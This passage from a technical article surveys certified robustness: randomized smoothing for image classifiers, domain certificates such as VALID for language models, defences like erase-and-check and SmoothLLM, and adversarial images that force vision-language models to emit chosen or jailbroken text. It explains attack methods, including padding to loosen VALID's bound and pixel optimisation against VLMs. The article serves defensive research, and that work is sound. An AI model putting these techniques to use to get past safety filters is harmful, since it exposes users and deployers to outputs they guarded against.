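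A single $\sigma$ still treats all directions alike, although a classifier may tolerate large changes in one direction and almost none in another. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, give every pixel value its own noise level $\sigma_i$, collected in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ with entries $\sigma_i^2$. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid:

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \;\le\; r, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

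For a fixed $\Sigma$, this follows from the original theorem. Dividing each pixel value by its own $\sigma_i$ makes the noise equally strong in all directions. The theorem then certifies a ball in the rescaled space, which corresponds to an ellipsoid in the original space.

Ellipsoids have no single radius, so Eiras and colleagues compare them by volume. They define a proxy radius, $r\,(\prod_i \sigma_i)^{1/n}$ for $n$ pixel values, which equals the ordinary radius when all the $\sigma_i$ are the same. An ellipsoid can have a large volume and still be narrow in one direction. With two pixel values, noise levels $\sigma_1 = 0.25$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, and $r = 1.28$, the proxy radius is 0.64, the same as in the example above, but changing the first value by just over 0.32 leaves the certified region.

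ANCER guards against this by requiring the ellipsoid to contain the best ball found with a single noise level, then enlarging the ellipsoid as far as it can. The *ANCER* project page shows pictures next to practically indistinguishable copies that lie outside the best ball but inside the ellipsoid.

The next table gives the certified accuracy that Eiras and colleagues measured for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method. The radius is Euclidean, and for ANCER it is the radius of the largest ball inside the certified ellipsoid.

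| Noise | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51% | 27% | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| One level per picture | 62% | 39% | 59% | 46% | 24% |
| One level per pixel value (ANCER) | 77% | 53% | 70% | 62% | 42% |

The fixed-noise figures are higher than those of Alfarra and colleagues at the same radius, so only comparisons within one paper are safe. The gains also depend on the network. On a network trained with a method called MACER, ANCER certified 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 1, while fixed noise certified 37%. Sometimes the ellipsoid adds volume without helping in the worst direction. In a version for the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, ANCER doubled the average proxy radius on ImageNet to 1.513 compared with using one noise level per picture, but the average certified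 radius rose only from 0.729 to 0.730.

ANCER's ellipsoids can stretch only along the pixel axes. A safe direction normally involves many pixels, so *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) rotates the ellipsoid. Optimising the rotation would take too much computation, so *RANCER* derives it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the classifier's error. This matrix describes how the error curves around the picture. Its eigenvectors become the ellipsoid's axes, and *RANCER* then optimises the length of each axis as ANCER does.

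On CIFAR-10, RANCER raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from ANCER's 43% to 48%. This ANCER figure is far below the 77% in the table above. The fixed-noise baseline fell from 56% at radius 0.25 to 1% at 0.5, which suggests that the network was smoothed with weak noise, whereas Eiras and colleagues reported the best of several noise levels. The five-point gain may not carry over to stronger baselines.

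Researchers outside the group have worked on the same problem. In *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural network certification*, Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon also criticised ANCER for lacking an invariance and proposed a remedy based on Riemannian geometry. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) project images into a lower-dimensional space and smooth there. They report certified volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods.

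Such ratios can make a small difference in radius look large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so increasing the proxy radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about $1.01^{3072}$, or 19 trillion.

### Does the theorem survive variable noise?

The original proof compares noisy copies of $x$ with noisy copies of $x+\delta$ and assumes that both have the same noise level $\sigma$. If the method picks a new $\sigma$ for every picture, an attacked picture may get a different $\sigma$ from the original. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the computed radius can be wrong.

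Súkeník and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. A classifier outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the computed radius keeps growing as $\sigma$ increases, because nearly every noisy copy lands outside the circle at any $\sigma$. With enough search steps, the method certifies the output 0 for a radius well beyond 50, which includes the origin. But if the search at the origin starts from $\sigma = 0.25$, it settles on weak noise and the method outputs 1, contradicting the certificate.

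The difficulty is greater in high dimensions because Gaussian noise with many components has almost the same length every time. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the length is about 27.7 when $\sigma = 0.5$, with a standard deviation of only 0.35, and about 26.1 when $\sigma = 0.47$. A classifier could therefore tell the two noise levels apart by length alone and give each a different label, so changing $\sigma$ would change the smoothed label even if the picture stayed the same.

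The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it has to allow for such a classifier. Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much the noise level $\sigma$ can fall between a picture and its neighbour before certification becomes impossible. When 99.9% of the noisy copies agree, the neighbour's $\sigma$ must be at least 90.8% of the original picture's on MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. To certify a useful radius, the two values must be closer still. The gradient search does not ensure that $\sigma$ stays this steady from one picture to the next.

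Alfarra and colleagues recognised the problem and added a memory to later versions of their method, which ANCER and RANCER also use. The system stores every picture it has classified, with its label and certified region. For each new picture, it compares the result with the stored ones:

- If the new picture lies inside a stored region with a different label, it receives the stored label, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
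- If the picture lies outside but the two regions overlap and the labels differ, the new region shrinks until they no longer overlap.
- If the labels agree, nothing changes.

No two stored regions with different labels can then overlap, so the certificates never contradict each other. An ordinary certificate describes a fixed function, so any copy of the classifier, at any time, gives the same label throughout the region. With the memory, the label depends on the picture and all earlier inputs, so the certificate instead guarantees that this particular copy, with this particular memory, will be consistent with its earlier answers.

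Súkeník and colleagues point out that two phones with the same classifier and separate memories may therefore disagree inside a region that one of them has certified. The result also depends on the order of the pictures, which gives an attacker a new way to attack. For example, if an altered picture arrives first and is mislabelled, the genuine picture will get the same wrong label if it arrives later and lies within the stored region. In many attacks the genuine picture never arrives, so consistency with past answers helps little.

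Their most damaging objection is that once the memory enforces consistency, the certificate is true for any radius, whether or not it comes from the formula for $R$. An absurd method that gave every CIFAR-10 test picture a radius of 4 or 5 would beat every published one, because the 10,000 pictures are so far apart that Súkeník and colleagues expect few or no overlaps.

Alfarra and colleagues considered arbitrary radii and argue that large ones would eventually fail, because new pictures would fall into regions with the wrong label, which would lower accuracy. That is right for a system that sees a dense stream of similar pictures. But the standard test sets contain no such stream, and in their own experiments no two regions with different labels ever overlapped. They present this as reassurance that the memory rarely has to intervene. It also means that the experiments never tested the radii,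 so a high score on these benchmarks can't distinguish a sensible radius from an arbitrary one. ANCER abstains whenever two regions intersect, which makes the comparison with fixed noise stricter but doesn't solve this problem.

A sound version without memory exists, and its gains are much smaller. Súkeník and colleagues let $\sigma$ depend on how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and force it to change slowly:

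$$|\log \sigma(x_0) - \log \sigma(x_1)| \le \rho\,\|x_0 - x_1\|_2$$

They used $\rho = 0.01$ or $0.02$ in the main comparison. The certificate allows for the most extreme noise level that any neighbour could have. Varying the noise certified more pictures than fixed noise did at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, and generally fewer at 0.5. Clean accuracy did not change significantly. The calculation was too numerically unstable to use on ImageNet. They also proved that, for a given noise level and vote at a picture, varying the noise elsewhere can never give a larger certified radius than keeping it constant.

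The fixed-noise percentages in the table above are therefore based on certificates for a fixed classifier, whereas the variable-noise percentages are based on claims of consistency, with a radius taken from a theorem whose conditions no longer hold.

### Rotations, ensembles and confidence

Other extensions keep the noise fixed and change what it acts on or what the certificate covers. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, so the change has a large Euclidean norm even though the picture looks almost the same. DeformRS, which Alfarra also led, adds noise to the parameters of the deformation instead of the pixels. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, so the smoothed classifier returns the most common label among copies rotated by random angles, and the same formula gives a radius in degrees. With $\sigma = 10°$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the label is guaranteed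 not to change for rotations up to 12.8°.

The approach also covers translation, scaling and fields that move each pixel separately. On ImageNet, it reached 39% certified accuracy against rotations of up to 10° in either direction. The argument relies on two successive rotations being equal to one rotation by the sum of their angles. This is only approximately true for digital pictures, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and loses the corners.

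In the 2023 Oxford paper *Certifying Ensembles*, Aleksandar Petrov, Francisco Eiras and colleagues asked whether averaging several robust classifiers produces a more robust one. Earlier analyses described a classifier by its Lipschitz constant, a single number that limits how fast its output can change. Petrov and colleagues replaced this number with a set $S$ of every gradient the classifier can have, which also captures the direction of change. They derived conditions under which an ensemble is more robust than any of its members, and others under which it is less robust.

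Averaging two classifiers can give one that is more robust than either, or one that is less robust than the better of the two. Suppose two classifiers choose between the same two classes, and on a given picture both favour the same class by a lead of $m$. Changing the first pixel value by $\delta_1$ can reduce the first classifier's lead at a rate of up to $a$, but doesn't affect the second classifier. Changing the second pixel value by $\delta_2$ does the reverse. Each classifier alone is safe within a radius of $m/a$. The average is safe as long as $|\delta_1| + |\delta_2| < 2m/a$, a region that contains a ball of radius $1.41\,m/a$. This radius is larger because the classifiers are weak in different directions, so the smallest change that could defeat the average is spread over both pixel values. If they were weak in the same direction and one had a smaller lead, the average's radius would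 fall between theirs.

An attacker may also change a classifier's confidence without changing the label. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and a doctor or a self-driving car may rely on that confidence. In an ICLR 2025 paper with Torr and Bibi as the last authors, Cornelius Emde, Francesco Pinto and colleagues showed that attacks can badly damage calibration and proposed certificates for it.

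Smoothing limits how far the confidence can move. If the smoothed confidence is $p$, a change of norm $\|\delta\|_2$ keeps it between

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move a confidence of 90% to anywhere between 78% and 96%. The Brier score, a measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its worst case is easy to find because it occurs when every correct answer gets the lowest permitted confidence and every wrong answer gets the highest. The expected calibration error, another measure, is computed by grouping answers by confidence. Because an attacker can move answers between groups, finding its worst case is a combinatorial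 problem, for which Emde and colleagues compute approximate bounds.

### How much protection is it?

Certification is slow because the network has to classify many copies of each picture. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each ImageNet picture, which took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain by finding a change that splits the vote almost evenly.

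The group's extensions require more time and memory. On CIFAR-10, Rumezhak and colleagues measured 4.2 seconds per picture for fixed noise, 7.65 for ANCER and 19.1 for RANCER. RANCER also stores a rotation matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers for every picture in its memory. At ordinary precision, each matrix takes about 38 megabytes, and one for an ImageNet picture would take about 90 gigabytes. The memory grows with use, and the system must compare each new picture with everything in it. Eiras and colleagues recommend ANCER for offline applications where speed is not critical.

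A larger limitation is that the certified changes are small in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a change within the usual budget of 8 can have a Euclidean norm of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.74. With fixed noise, Alfarra and colleagues certified 3.3% of pictures at radius 1.75. De Jorge and colleagues' most robust network kept 51% accuracy under a PGD attack with that budget. The gap is large, although the 3.3% is a proven minimum and the 51% is only an upper limit.

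It is even larger on ImageNet. A radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by only a third of one brightness level. A radius of 3, which Cohen and colleagues certified for 12% of pictures, allows just under two levels. They note in the method's favour that pictures with higher resolution stay recognisable under stronger noise, so $\sigma$ can grow with the size of the picture.

Real attackers have no reason to keep the Euclidean norm of their changes small. Súkeník and colleagues mention stickers on a traffic sign as an example. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224 by 224 picture and changes each value there by 100 levels has a norm of about 15, several times the largest radius in any of these experiments. DeformRS extends the proofs to some visible changes, but only those that a few parameters or a smooth movement of pixels can describe. The proofs are even harder to extend to text. You can't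 add a little Gaussian noise to a word, so certificates for language models have to start from a different kind of guarantee.

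## Can a language model's output be certified?

Researchers have proved guarantees about language models, but each is much narrower than a guarantee that the model is safe. The Oxford group's main result puts an upper limit on the probability that a chatbot produces one particular off-topic text, whatever the user types. Other researchers certify that a filter still recognises a harmful prompt after an attacker has added a few tokens. Others put an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt.

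Image certificates depend on distances that have no good counterpart in text. The smallest change to a text is a whole token, and one token can reverse the meaning. "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" differ by one word, while a complete rewording may preserve the meaning. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) describes the same difficulty for the descriptions that software agents read when they choose a tool. The inputs are discrete, the changes that matter are changes of meaning, and the system has no usable end-to-end gradient.

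The output is another obstacle to certification because a language model doesn't choose from a short list of labels. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it can produce about $10^{108}$ different texts of 20 tokens. Nobody can list all the harmful ones, and whether a text is harmful may depend on the question it answers.

### One text, any prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid both problems by changing what the certificate covers. They put no limit on the prompt, so they need no measure of distance between prompts. They also try to prevent off-topic answers instead of harmful ones. In their example, a health service deploys a general model to answer medical questions and doesn't want it to give users advice on tax fraud. Cornelius Emde led the work at Oxford, partly during an internship at KAUST, and Torr and Bibi are the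 last two authors.

The deployer first decides which texts are in the target domain, then chooses a forbidden set $F$ of other texts worth guarding against. Instructions for tax fraud belong in $F$, but "The sky is blue" repeated three times does not, because it harms nobody and no attacker would want it. A deployer may also forbid harmless texts such as love poems if requests for them would use up expensive computing time.

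The basic guarantee concerns a single text $y$. A system $M$ has an atomic certificate $\epsilon_y$ for that text if

$$M(y \mid x) \le \epsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

A domain certificate $\epsilon$ requires this bound to be at most $\epsilon$ for every text in $F$. In this section, $\epsilon$ is a probability, not a perturbation budget. Since nobody can list every text in $F$, Emde and colleagues take the largest bound over a finite collection of off-topic texts.

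### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID, combines two models. $L$ is the capable general model that writes the answers. $G$ is a small guide model that has learned only from in-domain text. $G$ assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the prompt, so an attacker can't change that probability by rewording the prompt. VALID then works as follows:

1. Draw an answer $y$ from $L$ and count its tokens, $N$.
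2. Compute $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)}$, which is large if $L$ finds the answer much more likely than $G$ does.
3. If the result is at most $kN$, return the answer.
4. Otherwise discard the answer and draw another, up to $T$ times in all. If none passes, abstain.

The threshold grows with length because the ratio does. Suppose $L$ gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while $G$ gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The ratio is then 2 per token for on-topic answers and 10 per token for off-topic answers. An on-topic answer of ten tokens has a ratio of 1,024, while an off-topic answer of three tokens has a ratio of 1,000, so any fixed threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second. A threshold of $kN$ allows an average ratio of $2^k$ per token at any length.

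The proof is short. A single try returns $y$ only if $L$ draws it, which has probability $L(y \mid x)$, and if $y$ passes the test. But $y$ passes only if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. The probability that one try returns $y$ is therefore either zero or at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and $T$ tries can multiply it by no more than $T$:

$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

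The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, which is why the bound also covers jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

For an off-topic answer of 20 tokens with the probabilities above, setting $k = 2$ and $T = 1$ gives a bound of $2^{40} \times 0.01^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$. Without VALID, $L$ would produce the answer with probability $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$, which is about 90 million times the bound. For an on-topic answer of the same length, the bound is about $10^{-14}$, above the $10^{-20}$ that $L$ gives it, so VALID lets it through.

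A successful jailbreak of $L$ does not help against this system. If it raises the probability of each off-topic token from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio rises from 10 to 90 and VALID rejects the answer. To pass the test, the attacker needs a prompt that lowers the answer's average probability per token to 0.04 or less, and $L$ will then almost never generate it.

Longer answers get tighter bounds only if $G$ assigns their tokens low enough probabilities. Each token multiplies the bound by $2^k$ and by the probability $G$ assigns to that token. With $k = 2$, the bound shrinks as long as the average probability is below 0.25. If $G$ assigned each token a probability of 0.3, the bound for 20 tokens would be about 38, which guarantees nothing.

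VALID's rejection rule comes from work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) limits how much more likely a model may be to produce an output than a "safe" model trained without the copyrighted work. Its procedure trains two models on separate parts of the data, so a work that appears in only one part can't have influenced both. In VALID, the guide is the model that wasn't trained on the unwanted material.

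### How tight the bounds are

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. For Shakespeare's plays and computer science news, $L$ was Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters. $G$ had 34 million parameters for Shakespeare and 109 million for the news. For medical questions, $L$ was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and $G$ had 184 million. The researchers trained the medical guide on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They took the off-topic answers from SQuAD, a set of general reading questions, after removing its medical categories.

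In every domain, at a threshold that wrongly refused 10% of in-domain answers, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$. For the medical system, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that $L$ gave the same text under an ordinary prompt. At a looser threshold, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of medical ones, and the median bound was 19 orders of magnitude below $L$'s probability.

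Those answers came from the datasets. In use, VALID has to judge answers that $L$ writes, and for these the bounds were much weaker at low rates of wrongful refusal. The table shows how many orders of magnitude the bound lies below $L$'s own probability for off-topic answers. A negative number means the bound is higher than that probability.

| Medical answers wrongly refused | Median off-topic answer | Least constrained tenth of off-topic answers |
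|---|---|---|
| 0% | −54 | −449 or lower |
| 1% | −10 | −198 or lower |
| 5% | 18 | −42 or lower |
| 10% | 33 | −8 or lower |
| 20% | 50 | 3 or lower |

The paper's main text highlights a median of 40 orders of magnitude for generated answers. According to this table, the system reaches that median only by refusing between 10% and 20% of legitimate answers. The comparison somewhat understates VALID's benefit, because the baseline is $L$ under an ordinary prompt, and a jailbreak could make the same answer far more likely. Even so, a deployer who can accept wrongly refusing only 1% of legitimate answers gets little from the certificate for at least half of these generated answers.

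The domain certificate is stricter because it depends on the worst text in the collection. With a single try, the medical system reached $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ while wrongly refusing 15% of in-domain answers. Allowing five tries roughly halved wrongful refusals at most thresholds while making the bound only five times larger. Retries don't help if $L$ runs at a temperature near zero, since it then produces nearly the same answer each time.

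Emde and colleagues recommend $\epsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a service that handles 10 requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. At $10^{-5}$, an attacker who always sent the best possible prompt could get the same forbidden answer up to 3,150 times a year. Tightening the certificate lowers accuracy: Llama 3 scored 73.4% on PubMedQA without VALID, 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with $10^{-10}$. These scores count a question as correct if $L$ picks the right option and VALID accepts the dataset's own long answer, so they don't directly measure the answers that users would receive.

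The system did worse on medical questions from a different source. On the medical parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 14.1% with $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$. Even with $\epsilon = 1$, which guarantees nothing for the worst text, it scored 37.1%, although the median off-topic text was still tightly constrained. Looser thresholds gave scores of 65%. Emde and colleagues attribute the drop to the guide, which was trained on PubMedQA, because many of the exam's questions and answers were unlike its training text. A deployer would therefore need training text that closely resembles what users will ask.

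Some choices in the experiments also favour VALID. For the news domain, the reported maximum probabilities are actually 99.99th percentiles, because junk strings that repeat the same phrase had the highest probability under both models. For the medical domain, the researchers removed ambiguous off-topic answers such as "10 million people every year" and focused on answers of at least 10 tokens. Both are reasonable for measuring typical behaviour, but a certificate is supposed to hold in the worst case.

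### What the bound leaves out

The certificate limits the probability of one exact text, but an attacker will usually accept any wording. With a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$, the combined bound reaches 1 at 100,000 different wordings. With the recommended $10^{-9}$, the limit rises from less than one success a year to about 315 if the attacker would accept any of 1,000 forbidden texts.

Adding up the bound over all forbidden texts of length $N$, written $F_N$, gives

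$$M(F_N \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(F_N).$$

With $k = 2$ and 20 tokens, the factor $2^{kN}$ is about a trillion. To keep the total below one in a million, $G$ would have to assign all forbidden 20-token texts a combined probability below $10^{-18}$. Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable and don't bound it.

Padding is another weakness. They discuss an attacker who asks the model to repeat a string that $G$ finds likely and then answer the harmful question. They think this is unlikely to work, because the attacker can't see $G$'s probabilities and $G$ has never seen the harmful material. But every predictable token raises the threshold by $k$ and hardly lowers $G(y)$. In the worked example, 20 tokens that $G$ considers nearly certain would raise the bound for the whole text from $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-16}$, and 47 would raise it above 1. The repetitive junk strings in the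 news data suggest that such padding exists. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer rule out anything useful to the attacker.

The guide also measures whether text is on topic, not whether it is true or safe, so it may give similar probabilities to a correct dose and a fatal one, or to advice and its opposite. Because it doesn't use the prompt, it can't detect when an acceptable sentence answers the wrong question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training $L$ to repeat the question's subject in its answer, and accept that VALID probably can't align a model, only limit which subjects it discusses.

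That makes VALID a poor fit for a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant covers nearly every subject, including chemistry, medicine and computer security, so its guide model would have to learn from text similar to harmful answers. The guide would then assign those answers a higher probability, which would loosen the bound.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a related objection to the copyright guarantee. It proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still let users copy a work verbatim, because the guarantee doesn't cover many prompts in combination. VALID is better protected against cleverly worded prompts, since its guide doesn't take them as input. Repetition still helps an attacker, because 1,000 requests can make a given text up to 1,000 times as likely to appear at least once.

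### Certificates for altered prompts

Other certificates are closer to those for images. They cover a limited set of changes to a harmful prompt that the system handles correctly. The simplest is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and refuses if the filter flags any of them as harmful. Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and the procedure tries every deletion of up to 20 tokens from the end. One of the shortened versions is then the original request. If the filter flags that request as harmful, the system refuses the prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added.

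The proof holds however the attacker chose the tokens, but only if their number and position are limited. The number of filter runs rises steeply as that limit loosens. For a 30-token prompt, the filter has to run four times to cover up to three tokens added at the end, 88 times if the three may form a block anywhere, and 4,526 times if they may be scattered through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. Accuracy on harmless prompts also falls as the erase length grows, because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. The certificate covers only additions to a request that the filter already detects, so it doesn't cover a role-play scenario that rewords the whole request.

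*SmoothLLM* (2023) uses the majority vote from randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most copies fail to jailbreak the model, the system returns one of the answers from that majority. The method assumes that these changes easily break attack strings found by an optimiser but leave an ordinary question readable.

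Its certificate assumes that an attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Suppose the random changes reach $k$ characters in 80% of copies. There is then a 98.8% probability that the attack fails in at least six of 11 copies. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with two kinds of attack, the ASR fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some point. The paper therefore allows for a small probability that an attack survives. If the attack still worked in 20% of the copies with at least $k$ changed characters, the guarantee in the example would fall from 98.8% to 83.4%.

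Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how the attack behaves, so someone has to measure the attack first, and a future attack may be less brittle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports near-zero success rates for two attacks under SmoothLLM, which is evidence about those two attacks only. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the disrupted prompts and gives a theoretical analysis that applies to any defence of this kind.

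A third approach counts changed tokens and so recovers a true radius. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make copies of a prompt that keep its fixed parts but randomly drop tokens from the part an attacker could control. Zehua Cheng works at Oxford, but nobody on the paper belongs to the Torr Vision Group. If the user's part has 50 tokens, each copy keeps 10 of them and the attacker has changed three, then 50.4% of copies contain none of the changed tokens. The attacker can shift the vote across copies by at most 49.6 percentage points, which is not enough to change the outcome of a nearly unanimous vote.

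A model that sees only a fifth of a prompt will often misunderstand it, so Cheng and colleagues also train the model to work with incomplete text. On Llama 3, they cut the ASR of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. The 1.2% was measured rather than proven, as the proof covers only attacks that change a few tokens, at most three in the example.

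### Bounding all harmful answers together

VALID covers every prompt but only one answer at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the prompt and bounds the total probability of all harmful answers, as judged by a separate classifier. The obvious method is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If 1,000 samples contain none, the standard 99% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.53%. For most safety-trained models, harmful answers are so rare that the lower bound stays at zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers as it writes and corrects for the steering, which raises the lower bound while keeping it rigorous. Such a bound can prove that a model is dangerous on a given prompt, but it doesn't apply to other prompts.

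*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) also bounds the total risk, but its method needs several models. The system draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the probabilities the other models assign it. It abstains after a set number of rejections. Suppose one of three models is compromised and assigns a harmful text a probability of 0.3, while the other two assign it one in a million. If the system uses the two lowest probabilities, it accepts about one in 100,000 draws of that text.

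The total chance of a harmful answer is then at most the average risk of the safest models in the group, multiplied by the number of tries. This limit covers all paraphrases of a harmful answer combined, which removes VALID's main gap. The guarantee depends on those models being safe, so a jailbreak that works on all of them defeats it. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method as fragile and impractical, and proposes a version that uses rejected answers to learn which models are unsafe for a given task.

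### Certificates for agents

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words, and most published guarantees about those actions are statistical. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* treats each run of an agent as a success or a failure and computes an upper bound on the success rate. The bound applies to a stated distribution of tasks and tools, so it is closer to a careful safety test than to a certificate against every attack. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for writing such specifications, partly so that policymakers and researchers who aren't engineers can check what someone has certified.

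One guarantee for agents covers the worst case, but for an attacker who alters the training data instead of the prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) divides 50,000 training examples among 500 models, so each altered example can affect only one model. The models then vote on which tool to call. In the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the outcome. Training took less than two hours on one graphics card, but running 500 models for each decision is too slow for real-time use without parallel hardware.

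*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no method can certify every safe agent. It models agents as computer programs and a certification method as a procedure that lists only safe agents. For every such procedure, the paper constructs an agent that is safe on every input but never appears on the list. Individual agents can still receive valid certificates, but the lack of one doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous.

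*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for putting the guarantee outside the model. It treats the model as an untrusted component and uses ordinary software to enforce the rules, as an operating system does for an unfamiliar program. The paper analyses 11 real attacks on agents and describes how such rules could have prevented them. For example, software can block payments to unknown accounts without anyone having to define harmful text or limit what the model might write.

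The Oxford group's published work on computer-using agents is so far mostly about attacking them, although the group has a grant to work towards certifying them. The UK AI Security Institute, which awarded the grant, expected its grants to produce results within 12 months. As of July 2026, ML Anthology listed 68 publications by Bibi, including two versions of the study on attacking such agents with image patches, but none with a title about certifying them.

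## What can an adversarial image make a vision-language model do?

An attacker who has a vision-language model's weights can alter an image so that the model repeats a chosen phrase, answers requests it would normally refuse, writes far more than usual or gets questions wrong. Researchers demonstrated all of these on open models in 2023 and early 2024. Only answering normally refused requests counts as a jailbreak. The three studies with Oxford co-authors mainly measured failures other than jailbreaks.

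The models in these experiments are now obsolete, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The method still applies to any VLM whose gradients an attacker can compute, but only new tests can show how well it works on a newer model.

### Choosing the words and optimising the pixels

The attacker chooses one or more prompts $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and, for each, the text $y_i$ that the model should produce. The attack looks for a single change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes all these texts likely:

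$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid x+\delta,\; q_i\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of producing the whole text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token of a ten-token text has a probability of 0.1, the model will produce the text about once in 10 billion tries. If each has a probability of 0.95, the model will produce it about 60% of the time.

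The attacker feeds the model the desired text instead of waiting for it to generate any. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in that text, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value. PGD then works as it does against a classifier.

Text is harder to optimise than an image. An attacker can change pixel values in small steps, but can only change text by swapping whole tokens, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

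In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two text attacks on GPT-2, an early language model, using cases built by brute force so that each had a known solution. The better attack solved 11% of the cases, and 31% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. Against Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, neither attack produced toxic text in more than 8% of cases. Because the attacks also failed on most of the GPT-2 cases, which all had solutions, their low success rate against Vicuna was weak evidence that it was robust.

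Carlini and colleagues used adversarial images to make all four VLMs they tested, including LLaVA and two versions of MiniGPT-4, produce a chosen toxic phrase in every attempt. The task was easy because the attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, had no tight limit on how much it could change the image, and counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the answer. The prompts came from ordinary conversations, so the 100% success rate measures forced output, not jailbreaks.

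*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), by Qi, Henderson and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford, studied jailbreaks. They altered a picture of a panda to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, using no prompts in the optimisation. They then showed the picture to MiniGPT-4 with each of 40 harmful instructions and read ten answers to each.

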